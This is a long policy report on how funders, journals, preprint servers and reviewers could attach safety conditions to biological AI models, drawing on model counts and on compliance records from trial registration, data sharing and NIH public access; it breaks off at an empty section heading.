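Universities produced the vast majority of the 1,196 models, followed by research institutes and then companies. Companies are far more prominent among the notable models. The United States and China together account for most of the models. Epoch AI treats these as broad patterns because it had information on organisations and countries for only 865 models, about 72% of the total. Of those 865, 29% came from collaborations between countries.

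The best figures for each country's share of models come from small samples. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a research hackathon paper, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) traced 103 of Epoch AI's 361 protein-engineering models to a country through the corresponding author. Of these, 42 (41%) were American and 11 (11%) were British. The American share was higher, at 58%, in the 59 publications that Bloomfield and his co-authors examined in 2024, partly because they counted a paper as American if any of its authors worked in the United States.

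The second survey is the Global Risk Index of biological tools, built by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They identified 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced, which came from 24 countries (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They scored each tool on what it could contribute to misuse and on how mature and available it was. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 received the highest rating, "Red", and another 15 were "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case assessment. More than 60% of the Red tools, so at least eight, are open source.

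### How many models have safeguards

Epoch AI counts a safeguard only if the developers took a concrete step to reduce misuse, such as filtering outputs, restricting access or removing dangerous sequences from the training data. A statement that the benefits outweigh the risks does not count. By this definition, 3.2% of the models have a documented safeguard, and over half of those are general-purpose chatbots from the leading AI companies. Among all the other models, the share is 1.4%, or about 17 models. Only 2.5% of all models have a documented risk assessment.

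The other 98.6% of biological developers were not necessarily careless, since most of their models probably need no safeguard and some developers may have taken precautions that they didn't describe. The share of risky models with a safeguard would be a more useful figure, but Epoch AI leaves safeguard details out of its public database and gives them only to people with a legitimate interest.

Developers have openly released the code for running about 58% of the models, the training data for 46% and the weights for 23%. Only 3.8% are available solely through an API. The figure for weights may be too low, because Epoch AI's extraction rules required an explicit statement in the paper that the weights were open, and some authors only link to a repository. Even so, a condition that mentioned only weights would miss many developers who publish the code and data others could use to retrain the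 model.

### Estimates of what each condition would cover

Epoch AI's database has no field for funders, so any estimate of the share of models a grant condition would cover depends on assumptions. The assumptions here are that between 41% and 58% of models are American, that universities and research institutes build 80% of those, and that 75% of that academic work has federal money. The 41% to 58% range comes from the two samples above. The 80% is a guess at what "vast majority" means. The 75% is an estimate for American research on human pathogens, and it may not hold for software.

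Low estimate = 41% × 80% × 75% ≈ 25%

High estimate = 58% × 80% × 75% ≈ 35%

A condition could instead cover all model development at any institution that receives federal life-science money, regardless of who paid for a particular model. The 2014 policy covered work with listed agents in this way. If nearly all American universities and institutes that build models take such money, the estimate rises to between 33% and 46%.

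At most about 50 models, or 4% of the total, had a paper in *Nature* or *Science*, the two most prestigious journals. Epoch AI counts every model with a paper in either journal as notable, and only 72 models are notable. Judging from Epoch AI's percentages, about 22 of those are chatbots, and many of the rest are notable for other reasons. The limit of 50 is slightly too low in the long run, because some papers that were still preprints will have been published in one of the two journals later.

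| Condition | Estimated share of the 1,196 models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US federal grants, funded projects only | 25–35% | Calculation above |
| US federal grants, whole institution | 33–46% | Same calculation without the 75% |
| Bio Funders Compact, three signatories | Under 2% | Guess |
| *Nature* and *Science* only | At most about 4% | Epoch AI's definition of "notable" |
| About 20 leading journals and conferences | 15–30% | Guess |

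The Compact's share is small because CEPI mainly funds vaccines and Sentinel Bio mainly funds biosecurity. A few new members could change that. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which has not signed, is on Epoch AI's list of organisations with notable models. If it joined, the Compact's share would rise more among leading models than among all models counted. Private funders can also pay for work in countries where American grant rules don't apply. Yassif told the National Academies workshop that pre-funding reviews could be especially useful outside the United States.

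Funding and publication conditions overlap because well-funded American laboratories often publish in leading journals. If federal grants covered 30% of models, a shared journal rule covered 20%, and half of the models under the journal rule also had federal money, the two conditions together would cover 40% of models.

Covered by at least one = 30% + 20% − 10% = 40%

On these assumptions, 60% of models would fall outside both. Many would be Chinese or European academic models published in ordinary specialist journals.

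But a condition that covered 40% of all models could cover nearly all of the dangerous ones or hardly any. The Red tools are a better test, but RAND Europe and its partner have not named them, so outsiders can't check who paid for them or where the papers appeared. At least eight of the 13 Red tools are already open, and a new condition could affect only their successors.

Conditions could have more influence through the models that other developers build on. Epoch AI found that 253 of its 1,196 models are adaptations of existing ones, and 58 of those started from versions of one protein model, ESM-2. A condition that covered the next widely used base model would indirectly affect dozens of later ones. But ESM-2 came from researchers at Meta, who needed no grant, and its weights have been public for years.

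### Ways round each condition

Authors who dislike a journal's rule can send the paper elsewhere. Imperiale warned the National Academies workshop that researchers may try one journal after another until they find one willing to publish. They can also post only a preprint, or skip the paper and put the model in a code repository or on a company's website, as Gitter said many developers do.

Epoch AI's count can't show how common that is, because its staff found most of the models through papers. A model that exists only as a download page would normally be missing from the count. If Gitter is right, every percentage in the table above is too high as a share of all existing models.

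None of these routes frees a university team from a grant condition, because the condition applies wherever the team releases its model. To avoid it, the team needs other money, perhaps from a company or from a philanthropist who doesn't ask about misuse. The work can also move abroad. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which builds, funds and hosts biological models, told the workshop that computational work is more portable than laboratory work, so people could more easily set up in another part of the world to avoid controls. According to *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026), fewer than 25 countries have a formal framework for overseeing dual-use research of concern.

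In an international collaboration, researchers can avoid a funder's conditions without moving abroad, because a partner whose own funder sets no conditions could hold the model weights and release them. An American funder can largely close this gap by making its grantee responsible for every collaborator who receives the model.

| Developer | Federal grant condition | Rule shared by leading journals |
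|---|---|---|
| US university team with a federal grant | Covered | Covered if it wants a leading journal |
| US university team with private money | Covered only if the condition applies to the whole institution | Covered if it wants a leading journal |
| University team in China or Europe | Usually not covered | Covered if it wants a leading journal |
| Company that publishes papers | Rarely covered | Covered |
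| Company or hobbyist who only posts online | Not covered | Not covered |

The fourth row matters because companies build many of the notable models. Several workshop participants noted that industry researchers have limited incentives to publish in traditional journals. Yet Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*, and Microsoft went to considerable expense to publish its screening study in *Science*. Prestige evidently still matters to some companies, so a journal rule could influence developers who are beyond the reach of grant officers.

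Only legislation could bind the developers in the last row, and only in countries that pass it. There may be few such developers, or at least few of their models may be dangerous. Aharony (2026) observes in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* that most development still takes place in academic laboratories, where researchers may resist closed models but may also be more willing to adopt safety practices.

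### Why one journal can't do much alone

Suppose ten equally respected journals receive ten papers a year apiece, each on a different higher-risk model. One journal starts requiring an outside safety review, which delays a paper by eight weeks. Moving a paper to another journal delays it by only two weeks and doesn't hurt its authors' careers. If eight of the strict journal's ten papers go elsewhere, only two of the 100 models get a review.

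Now suppose all ten journals adopt the rule on the same day. An author who wants to avoid the review must settle for a less respected journal, and most would rather wait eight weeks. If one in ten still goes elsewhere, each journal loses one paper instead of eight, and 90 of the 100 models get a review. The numbers are invented, but the two cases would differ with other numbers too, because only in the first does the author have an equally good alternative.

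Editors have a reason to let other journals go first. If nine journals adopt the rule and the tenth does not, the tenth can choose the best papers from authors who want to avoid a review. Each journal could promise to adopt the rule once, for example, eight of the ten had signed, so that no editor would risk losing papers by signing early. The journals that agreed to require GenBank deposits also acted as a group.

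A biosecurity rule has a weakness that the GenBank rule did not, because authors may have released the model's weights with a preprint before a journal can apply the rule. Journals would have to treat the unreviewed release of a high-risk model, whenever it happened, as grounds for refusing the paper, or persuade preprint servers to apply the same rule.

### What preprint servers and repositories check

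bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, screens every submission in two stages. As bioRxiv (2022) describes it, staff first check that the manuscript is complete and reports research with new data, and software looks for plagiarism. Volunteer senior scientists then consider whether the paper is biology and whether posting it could harm the public. They can refer doubtful cases to the server's content team, which may consult the founders or outside advisers. The process usually takes 24 to 48 hours, and about 5% of submissions fail to meet the criteria for one reason or another.

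The question about public harm is broad enough to include misuse, but bioRxiv's own example of a harmful paper is one that disputes the link between tobacco and cancer, where the danger is that readers will believe something false. medRxiv, its sister server for health research, explicitly screens for dual-use research of concern. Screening has to happen before posting because the original stays accessible even after authors withdraw a preprint, and medRxiv has removed papers for legal or safety reasons only in extremely rare cases.

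Many AI researchers post their papers on arXiv. Its volunteer moderators check whether a paper is original, substantive and properly presented. arXiv's published examples of reasons to decline a paper don't include possible misuse, though the list is not exhaustive. A team with a biological AI model can often choose between arXiv and bioRxiv, which screen papers differently.

Sever, who co-founded bioRxiv and medRxiv, told the National Academies workshop that both servers escalate their review with the risk, but need more resources and a better way to know what to worry about. Sharma and colleagues give some idea of the workload. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous agents, certain techniques and policy terms, and got 2,361 matches. A language model then scored the 1,000 most recent matches and flagged 232 for at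 least one sign of dual-use content.

If the other matches are similar, about 550 preprints would be flagged over the two years, or roughly 1% of the total. That is about five a week, which a small team of specialists could read. The estimate is very rough, because people have not checked the flags on a large scale. The main model's scores also varied between repeated runs and did not reach the usual standard for reliable conclusions on any of the 17 criteria.

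The method also suits laboratory papers better than AI models. A search for the names of dangerous agents would miss a general protein model that could help someone modify one. Servers would do better to ask authors about their training data and their plans for the weights, as in Part A of the sample checklist.

Jennifer Gibson of Dryad told the workshop that Dryad is the only general-purpose data repository that reviews what it publishes. GitHub and Hugging Face, where most developers put code and weights, let people publish files without prior review. Hugging Face lets developers "gate" a model, so that users must request access, but doesn't require it.

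Participants in the National Academies workshop disagreed about how much repositories add to the risk. Some thought GitHub was especially worrying because anyone can copy a project there, change it and share it. Others replied that much of the code is hard to run, and that a few well-maintained projects deserve more concern. If they are right, a hosting site could ask a few questions about biological models that are popular or packaged for immediate use, instead of examining every upload.

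### A common rule for preprint servers

In 2022, Smith and Sandbrink of the University of Oxford proposed that preprint servers coordinate. According to Laboratory Equipment's *Biosecurity in the Age of Open Science*, they saw an advantage in having only a few prominent servers (bioRxiv, medRxiv, arXiv and OSF Preprints). If one server flagged a paper as potentially concerning, the others could agree not to post it until a journal had peer-reviewed it.

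Four servers can coordinate more easily than hundreds of journals. The forum post *Biosecurity dual use filtering project proposal* quotes Sever as saying that arXiv and the two biology servers "already communicate regularly". The proposal would also give authors less reason to try one server after another, and it would send hard cases to journals, which have more time to consult specialists.

The agreement would work better for papers than for models, because authors could still upload a model's weights to a repository. It would therefore need support from journals and funders. If journals refused papers from authors who had released a flagged model without a review, most academics would have a reason to wait for the review, but developers who never intended to publish would not.

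### Measuring how much work moves elsewhere

Nobody knows how many developers would change outlets, funders or countries to avoid a safety condition. Journals could cheaply find part of the answer by recording how many authors withdraw a paper after seeing the safety questions, then searching for the same paper and model elsewhere over the next two years. They should do the same with papers on low-risk models for comparison, because authors also change journals for reasons unrelated to biosecurity.

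Epoch AI's database would provide a baseline if it included each model's funders, the outlet that published its paper, and the date its weights became public. Papers usually name their funders in the acknowledgements, so language models could extract most of this. Researchers could test Gitter's remark by drawing a random sample of biological models from the hosting sites and counting how many have no paper. RAND Europe could say how many of its 13 Red tools had federal funding or appeared in a leading journal, without naming any.

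Preprint servers could publish how many submissions they decline because of possible misuse, and how many of those later appear elsewhere. bioRxiv's 5% refusal rate combines every reason for refusal, so readers can learn almost nothing about biosecurity from it.

Suppose a shared journal rule affected 50 models a year. If five of them were released elsewhere with open weights and no review, most editors would probably consider the rule a success. If 35 were, the rule would mainly have changed where people publish.

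## Do researchers comply when money or publication depends on it?

Developers who are subject to a condition may ignore it, or fill in the form and carry on as before. Safety conditions on biological AI models are too new to have a track record, but funders and journals have set many other conditions over the past twenty years, and several studies have measured how researchers responded.

### Trial registration before and after 2005

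Companies and universities could once leave a clinical trial unreported if they disliked the result. A public registry makes this harder because it shows that the trial began. The US government opened one, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but the law required researchers to register only some drug trials. In 2004 a committee of leading medical journals announced that its members would stop considering unregistered trials for publication. Starting in July 2005, researchers had to register new trials before enrolling the first patient, and they had until September 13 of that year to register older ones.

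*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) compared the registry before and after the September 13 deadline. Entries rose by 73% in under five months, from 13,153 to 22,714, with a spike in the weeks around the deadline. Among trials that test a treatment, those from universities, foundations and similar bodies rose from 273 to 4,825, and those from companies more than doubled. The study had no control group, but it is hard to think of another cause for a spike at that time. Of the company trials added in those months, 45% were of a kind that US law did not require anyone to register, compared with 4% of the company trials already there in May.

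But many of the entries were incomplete or vague. Companies left the field for the trial's main outcome blank in 24% of their new records. The registry had made this field optional for companies, and Pfizer filled it in for 99% of its new trials while Novartis did so for 3%. Zarin and colleagues read 657 of the main-outcome entries that the ten largest drug companies did provide and judged 17% of them vague.

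Many researchers also registered too late. Registering a trial after it starts gives less protection, because the team may already have seen some results when it states what it set out to measure. *When are clinical trials registered?* (Harriman and Patel, 2016) found that researchers had registered only 33 of 108 trials published in a group of journals in 2013 in advance. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* covered 149 published COVID-19 trials and found that 69% of those in journals that follow the editors' rule had been registered in advance, compared with 26% of those in other journals. Part of that gap probably exists because careful researchers choose stricter journals.

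*The BMJ* enforces the rule that clinical trials must be registered in advance. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) traced 176 trials submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Of these, 155 were later published, in *The BMJ* or elsewhere, including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the same rule. Only about one paper in six disclosed the problem.

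The submission form had also asked authors whether they had registered their trials in advance. Of 72 authors who had registered late and answered the question, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question, and editors had already flagged these trials, so the figure doesn't measure how often authors in general give false answers. An editor could disprove these answers by comparing two dates, but an attestation about what an AI model can do would be much harder to disprove.

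### A checklist that nobody checked

The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should report, such as whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random. Many journals endorse the guidelines, but this has little effect on what authors report. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether requiring a completed checklist would improve reporting.

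The IICARus trial randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* into two halves. Staff handled one half in the usual way. For the other half, they told authors that the paper could not advance until they returned a checklist giving the page where each item appeared. However, staff sent the paper on anyway if the authors ignored a second request, and nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the study.

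The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and trained assessors scored them without knowing which group each came from. In the checklist group, 301 of the 332 authors (91%) had returned the form, but no paper in either group met all 38 parts of the guidelines. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant parts without the checklist and 39.5% with it. The share of papers describing how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%, and no other part clearly improved.

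This trial is the strongest evidence available against a condition that requires only paperwork, because random assignment rules out the possibility that more careful authors ended up in one group. The checklist also increased the median time papers spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

The Nature journals got more compliance with a similar policy. From May 2013 they required authors to complete a checklist when revising life-science papers, a stage when acceptance is close and authors have a good reason to cooperate. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) examined four items that matter most for avoiding bias in animal studies. Before the change, none of 203 papers reported all four; afterwards, 31 of 181 did. Among matched papers from other publishers, one reported all four before the change and one did afterwards.

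That study was not randomised, and five papers in six still fell short. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, a separate analysis that used software to score papers, supports the same conclusion. *Nature*'s average score for rigour rose markedly after the journal pressed authors on these points, while the score at *PNAS*, which had published reports urging more rigour, barely changed.

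Hair and colleagues suggest checking compliance and concentrating on a few important items. The wording of those items matters too, because the study's assessors agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper's title named the species, but less often than chance would predict on one statistical question.

### Promises to share data

Many journals require authors to say whether they will share their data. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) examined every article that 333 journals from one publisher released in January 2019. In 1,792 of them, the authors had said they were willing to share their data. When the researchers asked for it, only 254 authors replied and 122 (6.8% of the 1,792) provided it. According to the study, authors who make no such statement share at about the same rate.

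A smaller study found that reminders don't help much either. In *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, Savage and Vickers (2009) asked ten teams for their data, and four refused. When reminded of the journals' explicit data-sharing rule, none of the four changed its answer.

Promises to share data on request fail partly because only the person who asked sees the breach. Researchers comply far more often when they must put data in a public repository before publication. In a survey described in *Codifying Collegiality*, 90% said they always deposited data in a repository when a journal required it. People tend to overstate their own good behaviour, but that can't fully explain the gap between 90% and the 6.8% who shared data on request.

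Researchers who work out the shapes of proteins now deposit them in a shared database almost routinely. The National Research Council's *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials* (2003) explains how that happened. In 1989 the field's international union called for deposits at publication, but allowed authors to keep the data private for a year so that they could use it first. By the early 1990s many journals and the main US funders had adopted the rule. The report calls adoption by all the key funders and the most prestigious journals "pivotal". Several journals later adopted and enforced a stricter version, although some opponents had argued that journals would be unable to enforce it.

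### What happened when funders withheld money

NIH has used three levels of pressure to get the researchers it funds to share their papers. In May 2005 it asked them to put their accepted papers in PubMed Central, a free online archive. In the early months, researchers submitted fewer than 5% of eligible papers. Congress then turned the request into a requirement for papers accepted from April 2008, and compliance rose to about 75% by 2012. In 2013 NIH began to delay the next yearly payment on a grant if papers funded by that grant were missing from the archive. Monthly submissions roughly doubled around the time of the change, and compliance soon passed 80%.

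| NIH public-access rule | Approximate compliance |
|---|---|
| Request, from 2005 | Under 5% |
| Requirement, from 2008 | 75% by 2012 |
| Requirement with delayed payments, from 2013 | Over 80% |

Compliance rose most when NIH made depositing papers compulsory, before it used any penalty. Publishers contributed to the increase, as many began depositing papers for their authors. The delayed payments mainly affected researchers who still had not complied. NIH could identify them easily because every archived paper has a reference number, which grant holders had to include in their progress reports.

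Britain's National Institute for Health Research holds back part of a grant until the final report is published. An-Wen Chan of the University of Toronto told a workshop that 96% of the research the institute funds gets published, nearly twice the average for funding agencies (National Academies, *Enhancing Scientific Reproducibility in Biomedical Research Through Transparent Reporting*, 2020). The institute also runs its own journals, which makes publication easier. The sample grant clause given earlier also holds back part of an award, the final 10%.

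Funding conditions can also have no visible effect. From April 2007, Japan's health ministry required applicants for its research grants to register their trials. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* shows that registrations in one of the country's main registries had peaked at the journals' deadline in 2005, then stayed below 40 a month until the middle of 2008. The ministry may have funded too few trials for its rule to noticeably change the total.

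### A law whose fines went unused

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the main data. Regulators can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* says that many sponsors ignored the requirement and that officials did little to enforce it.

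Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2011) reported in *The ClinicalTrials.gov results database* that in 2010 the site was receiving about 330 new registrations a week but only 30 new sets of results. These figures do not give a compliance rate, because results fall due years after registration and the law exempts many trials. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at the University of Oxford calculated one in a 2020 study in *The Lancet*. Sponsors had reported results for 64% of the 4,209 trials whose results were due, and had met the deadline for 41%. Regulators had not yet fined any sponsors, and they sent their first formal notice of non-compliance only in April 2021.

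This should worry supporters of legislation on biological models. The trial-results law covers private companies as well as grant holders and carries far larger penalties than a delayed grant payment, yet NIH got better compliance by delaying payments because it enforced that penalty. The comparison isn't quite fair, since writing up a trial's results takes much more work than uploading a finished paper. And 64% is still far better than the 6.8% who kept a private promise to share data. One likely reason is that anyone can check whether a trial's results are missing, and the Oxford team runs a public website that names the sponsors responsible.

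### How many dangerous projects the dual-use policies found

The rules on risky laboratory research most closely resemble a safety condition on AI models, and they have the poorest public record. The best source is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that between December 2017 and June 2024 NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the 15 agents and toxins on the dual-use list. Many projects last several years, so adding the annual figures together would count them more than once.

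The number of those projects that counted as dual-use research of concern is not public. Federal agencies send it, with a summary of the risks and precautions, to the president's homeland security adviser. Officials at one agency told GAO that they don't publish such information because nobody requires them to.

The record is clearer for the 2017 framework for enhanced pathogens. By July 2025, NIH had referred four projects to its parent department for the extra review. Researchers modified three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. NIH had first funded two of the four in 2013 and stopped them during the 2014 pause (GAO, 2023), so the framework produced only two referrals of new projects in more than seven years. The pause affected 21 projects by GAO's count and 18 by the Congressional Research Service's.

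There are several possible reasons why the count is only four. The framework covered a narrower class of work than the pause did. Some researchers may have avoided the subject after 2014. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute could also offer applicants the choice of dropping or changing the risky part of a proposal, and a project altered this way would not appear in the count, even though the rule had worked.

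Staff may also have missed projects. They had to refer work that researchers could "reasonably" anticipate would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but the department never defined this standard. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) concluded that officials could interpret it differently, so the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO recommended a written standard in January 2023, but the department had not produced one by December 2025.

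The US biosecurity advisory board also found in 2023 that the definition of an enhanced pathogen was too narrow, because a project could escape review if its starting material was not already considered highly transmissible and highly virulent. In 2016, the board had urged the government to oversee such work regardless of who funded it. The board is now unable to follow up. According to a February 2026 opinion article in Infection Control Today, only 5 of its 25 voting seats were filled and it had not met since November 2024.

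In its 2026 report, GAO asked the health department to publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the precautions taken and the number of higher-risk projects. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised more openness once a new policy was in place. The annual reports required by the July 2026 policy could supply some of this information. In a smaller change, universities with NIH money for work on engineered genetic material have had to post their biosafety committees' minutes online since June 2025.

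### Two cases in which penalties arrived late

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, used an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses, partly through the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The grant terms required the group to stop and report at once if a modified virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, but EcoHealth denied this. EcoHealth had also submitted one of its annual reports almost two years late.

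The health department's inspector general examined EcoHealth's NIH grant and said that NIH needed to improve its oversight (Fera, 2023, *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research*). In January 2025, long after the experiments had ended, the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. The grant's terms were clear enough, but they relied on the researchers to report on themselves, and NIH was slow to ask for a report that it could easily see was missing.

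Universities have more reason to fear a whistleblower on their own staff than an auditor. According to the National Academies, Duke University paid $112 million to settle a whistleblower's case over research misconduct in lung medicine. The case led to 17 retractions and, including the investigation, lasted from 2005 to 2019. University lawyers notice a settlement that large, but such cases are so rare and slow that an individual researcher may give the risk little weight.

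### Four features that seem to matter

Four differences among the conditions above seem to affect compliance: whether the duty is a simple yes-or-no act, whether outsiders can see if someone has done it, whether anyone checks, and whether anyone imposes the penalty.

| Condition | Yes-or-no act | Visible to outsiders | Someone checks | Penalty used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering a trial, 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at leading journals | Credible threat of refusal | Entries up 73% in under five months |
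| Registering it in advance | Yes | Yes, from the dates | Sometimes | Sometimes, but other journals accept the paper | 31% in one group of journals, 2013 |
| *PLOS ONE* checklist | Returning it is; meeting 38 requirements isn't | Only by studying the paper | No | No | 91% returned it; none fully complied |
| Sharing data on request | Yes | Only to the person who asks | Rarely | Rarely | 6.8% |
| NIH public access, after 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over 80% |
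| Posting trial results | Mostly | Yes | Rarely | No fines by early 2020 | 41% on time, 64% in all |
| Dual-use review | No | Hardly | Yes, but without a clear standard | Rarely | Unknown |

Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, and the four features tend to occur together, so it is difficult to say how much each one contributes. A simple act, for example, is easier to see, so it is also easier to check, and failing to do it is easier to punish. Compliance also depends on how much work the act takes and whether it benefits the researcher. Registering a trial takes an hour or two, and putting a paper in a free archive may win it more readers, but preparing a dataset for a stranger can take days, and the stranger may be a rival.

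Even so, the cases suggest that public visibility alone secures only partial compliance. Many researchers still fail to report trial results or register trials on time, although anyone can see both failures. Compliance was highest where a funder or editor also checked and was known to act on violations.

### Filing a risk assessment

If every project had to file a risk assessment, most would probably do so fairly quickly, because a missing document is easy to spot. If 91% of authors returned a long checklist under an empty threat, the compliance rate under a real one should be at least as high.

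Researchers who submit a required form may still fill it in badly. Many fields in the trial registry were left blank or vague, and the *PLOS ONE* authors gave page numbers for information that their papers often lacked. Many laboratories would probably paste in the same reassuring paragraph each time. A short factual form like the sample checklist would leave less room for this, and laboratories would have a reason to take care if a reviewer read even a random tenth of the forms and sent the poor ones back.

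Funders could also publish the project's title, risk level, reviewer's name and date from each assessment. None of this would help an attacker. Colleagues could notice if a model trained on viral data had been filed as very low risk, and the date would show whether the team assessed the risk before training or after the model was online.

### Running an evaluation

A laboratory can say it has tested its model for dangerous capabilities even if it ran a weak test, stopped early or reported only the results it liked. Outsiders can't easily check, because publishing the detailed results might itself create a hazard. In these respects, an evaluation is more like the checklist trial than like trial registration.

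The sample grant clause moves it closer to registration, because the funder sets the tests and an outside reviewer receives the full results. That reviewer could also repeat a small share of the runs, say 5%, on the same model, and the funder could ask about any discrepancy. This would cost little and would catch results that were entirely made up, though it would miss a team that had deliberately trained its model to do badly on the named test.

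As the earlier cost examples suggest, compliance would also depend heavily on who pays for the evaluation.

### Keeping weights under managed access

Part of this duty is easy to check, because anyone can find model weights posted on a public repository. A funder could search the main sites every month for its grantees' models. Private sharing is much harder to detect. Careless vetting is also hard to detect, because a laboratory that approves every applicant looks the same from outside as one that examines each request.

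Managed access also differs from all the conditions in the table because it never finishes. A researcher registers a trial once, but a laboratory must protect weights for years, through changes of staff and after the grant has ended. Small lapses add up. If each restricted model had a 5% chance a year of leaking or being released, the share still restricted after five years would be:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%

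Penalizing a violation after the fact also achieves less for biological AI models than for public access to papers. A researcher whose payment NIH delayed could still upload the missing paper, but a laboratory can't take back model weights it has released. A compliance rate of 80%, which would be a success for public access, would leave one in five restricted models permanently available to anyone.

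The laboratory could avoid much of this risk by giving the weights to an outside host and deleting its spare copies before the paper appears or the last payment is due. An editor or grant officer would then need to check only the host's reference number. The laboratory could still keep a hidden copy, but its continuing duties would be much lighter. The funder would inspect a few hosts instead of hundreds of laboratories, and could test them by submitting applications they should refuse.

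## Can reviewers judge the risk of a model before release?

A safety condition can fail even if every laboratory obeys it, because reviewers can misjudge a model's risk before release. Reviewers who are too lenient may let a dangerous model become permanently available, while overly strict ones delay or stop useful research.

### Why expert reviewers disagree

The experts who reviewed Twist Bioscience's paper with Microsoft disagreed widely, and the most cautious had the most influence. James Diggans told the National Academies workshop that each reviewer's opinion followed their own tolerance for risk, and that information was removed from the paper until everyone was satisfied. He described the comments as essentially opinions, because there is no established truth to check them against.

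Part of the problem is the rule for combining opinions. Suppose, as an illustration, that five people review a harmless passage and each has a 10% chance of objecting to it. If a single objection is enough to remove the passage:

Chance of removal = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If three of the five reviewers must object, the chance of removing harmless material falls below 1%. But a majority rule also misses more real hazards. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of objecting to a dangerous passage, the single-objection rule removes it 97% of the time and the majority rule 50%. A sensible compromise would let one objection trigger a closer look but not removal.

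EvolutionaryScale asked Nick Sofroniew's reviewers to consider concrete, immediate risks, and they reached agreement easily. But they were assessing models from a company that was willing to leave out viral data, while Diggans's reviewers had to decide how much to reveal about a flaw in existing defences. Two cases with such different tasks can't show how much the instruction mattered.

Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. Those who set hypothetical risks aside may agree only because they have stopped discussing the risks they disagree about. Even a single panel can change its mind within months, as the US advisory board did over the bird flu papers in 2012, though by then it was reviewing revised manuscripts.

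A planned exercise may show why evaluators disagree about a model's risk. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a group of evaluators from China, the EU, Britain and the United States who will all apply the same finding to decisions about safeguards, deployment and release. The organisers will try to separate disputes about the evidence from disputes about who might misuse the model and how much risk an organisation should accept. Better evidence could settle the first kind of dispute, but it could not settle how much risk to accept.

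### Questionnaires, proxy tests, evaluations and thresholds

Reviewers can use several methods to make their judgements less personal. The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Who can run it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What developers know about the model's data, purpose and release | Minutes to a few hours | Developers, with an editor or grant officer to read the answers | Abilities that developers haven't noticed or don't declare |
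| Proxy test | Performance on harmless tasks that need similar abilities | Low if a benchmark exists | Most developers | Whether the ability carries over to dangerous agents |
| Capability evaluation | Performance on tasks tied to a capability of concern | High: specialists, computing and security | Outside evaluators and large companies | Abilities that nobody tests for or that the testers fail to draw out |
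| If-then threshold | Whether a result is high enough to require a set action | Long negotiation, then little for each model | Funders, journals or an agency | Risks that fall outside the chosen measure |

A questionnaire-based review is more thorough if reviewers check the answers against published papers and consult specialists. Smith, Rose and colleagues defended this kind of review in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Biological tools differ so much that a test designed for one type may be useless for another, but reviewers can read about any of them. Smith and colleagues would use this reading to identify the riskiest categories, then decide whether those need direct tests.

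The centre and RAND Europe later took a similar approach in their Global Risk Index. RAND is now developing a continuously updated version and a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own models. RAND says the calculator will not certify that a model is safe. All these methods are weakened by the fact that a published description may not reveal what a model can do. Aharony makes this point about catalogues of models, and finds little published work that directly measures the security-relevant abilities of biological models.

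Proxy tests can measure some of a model's risk. In its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the US AI Safety Institute that developers already run benchmarks to show how well their models perform, and that some of these could double as safety tests. In biology, the same ability is often both useful and dangerous, so a good score can be evidence of both. ESM3's developers used an existing benchmark in this way to compare versions of the model trained with and without viral data. The benchmark uses 217 existing sets of laboratory measurements, so the test required no new experiments.

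A model that does well on a harmless proxy task may do badly on a dangerous one. NTI reports that biological foundation models still generalised poorly in new evaluations, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations. Proxy tests are therefore better for identifying models that need closer review than for estimating how dangerous those models are.

### What the newest evaluations can establish

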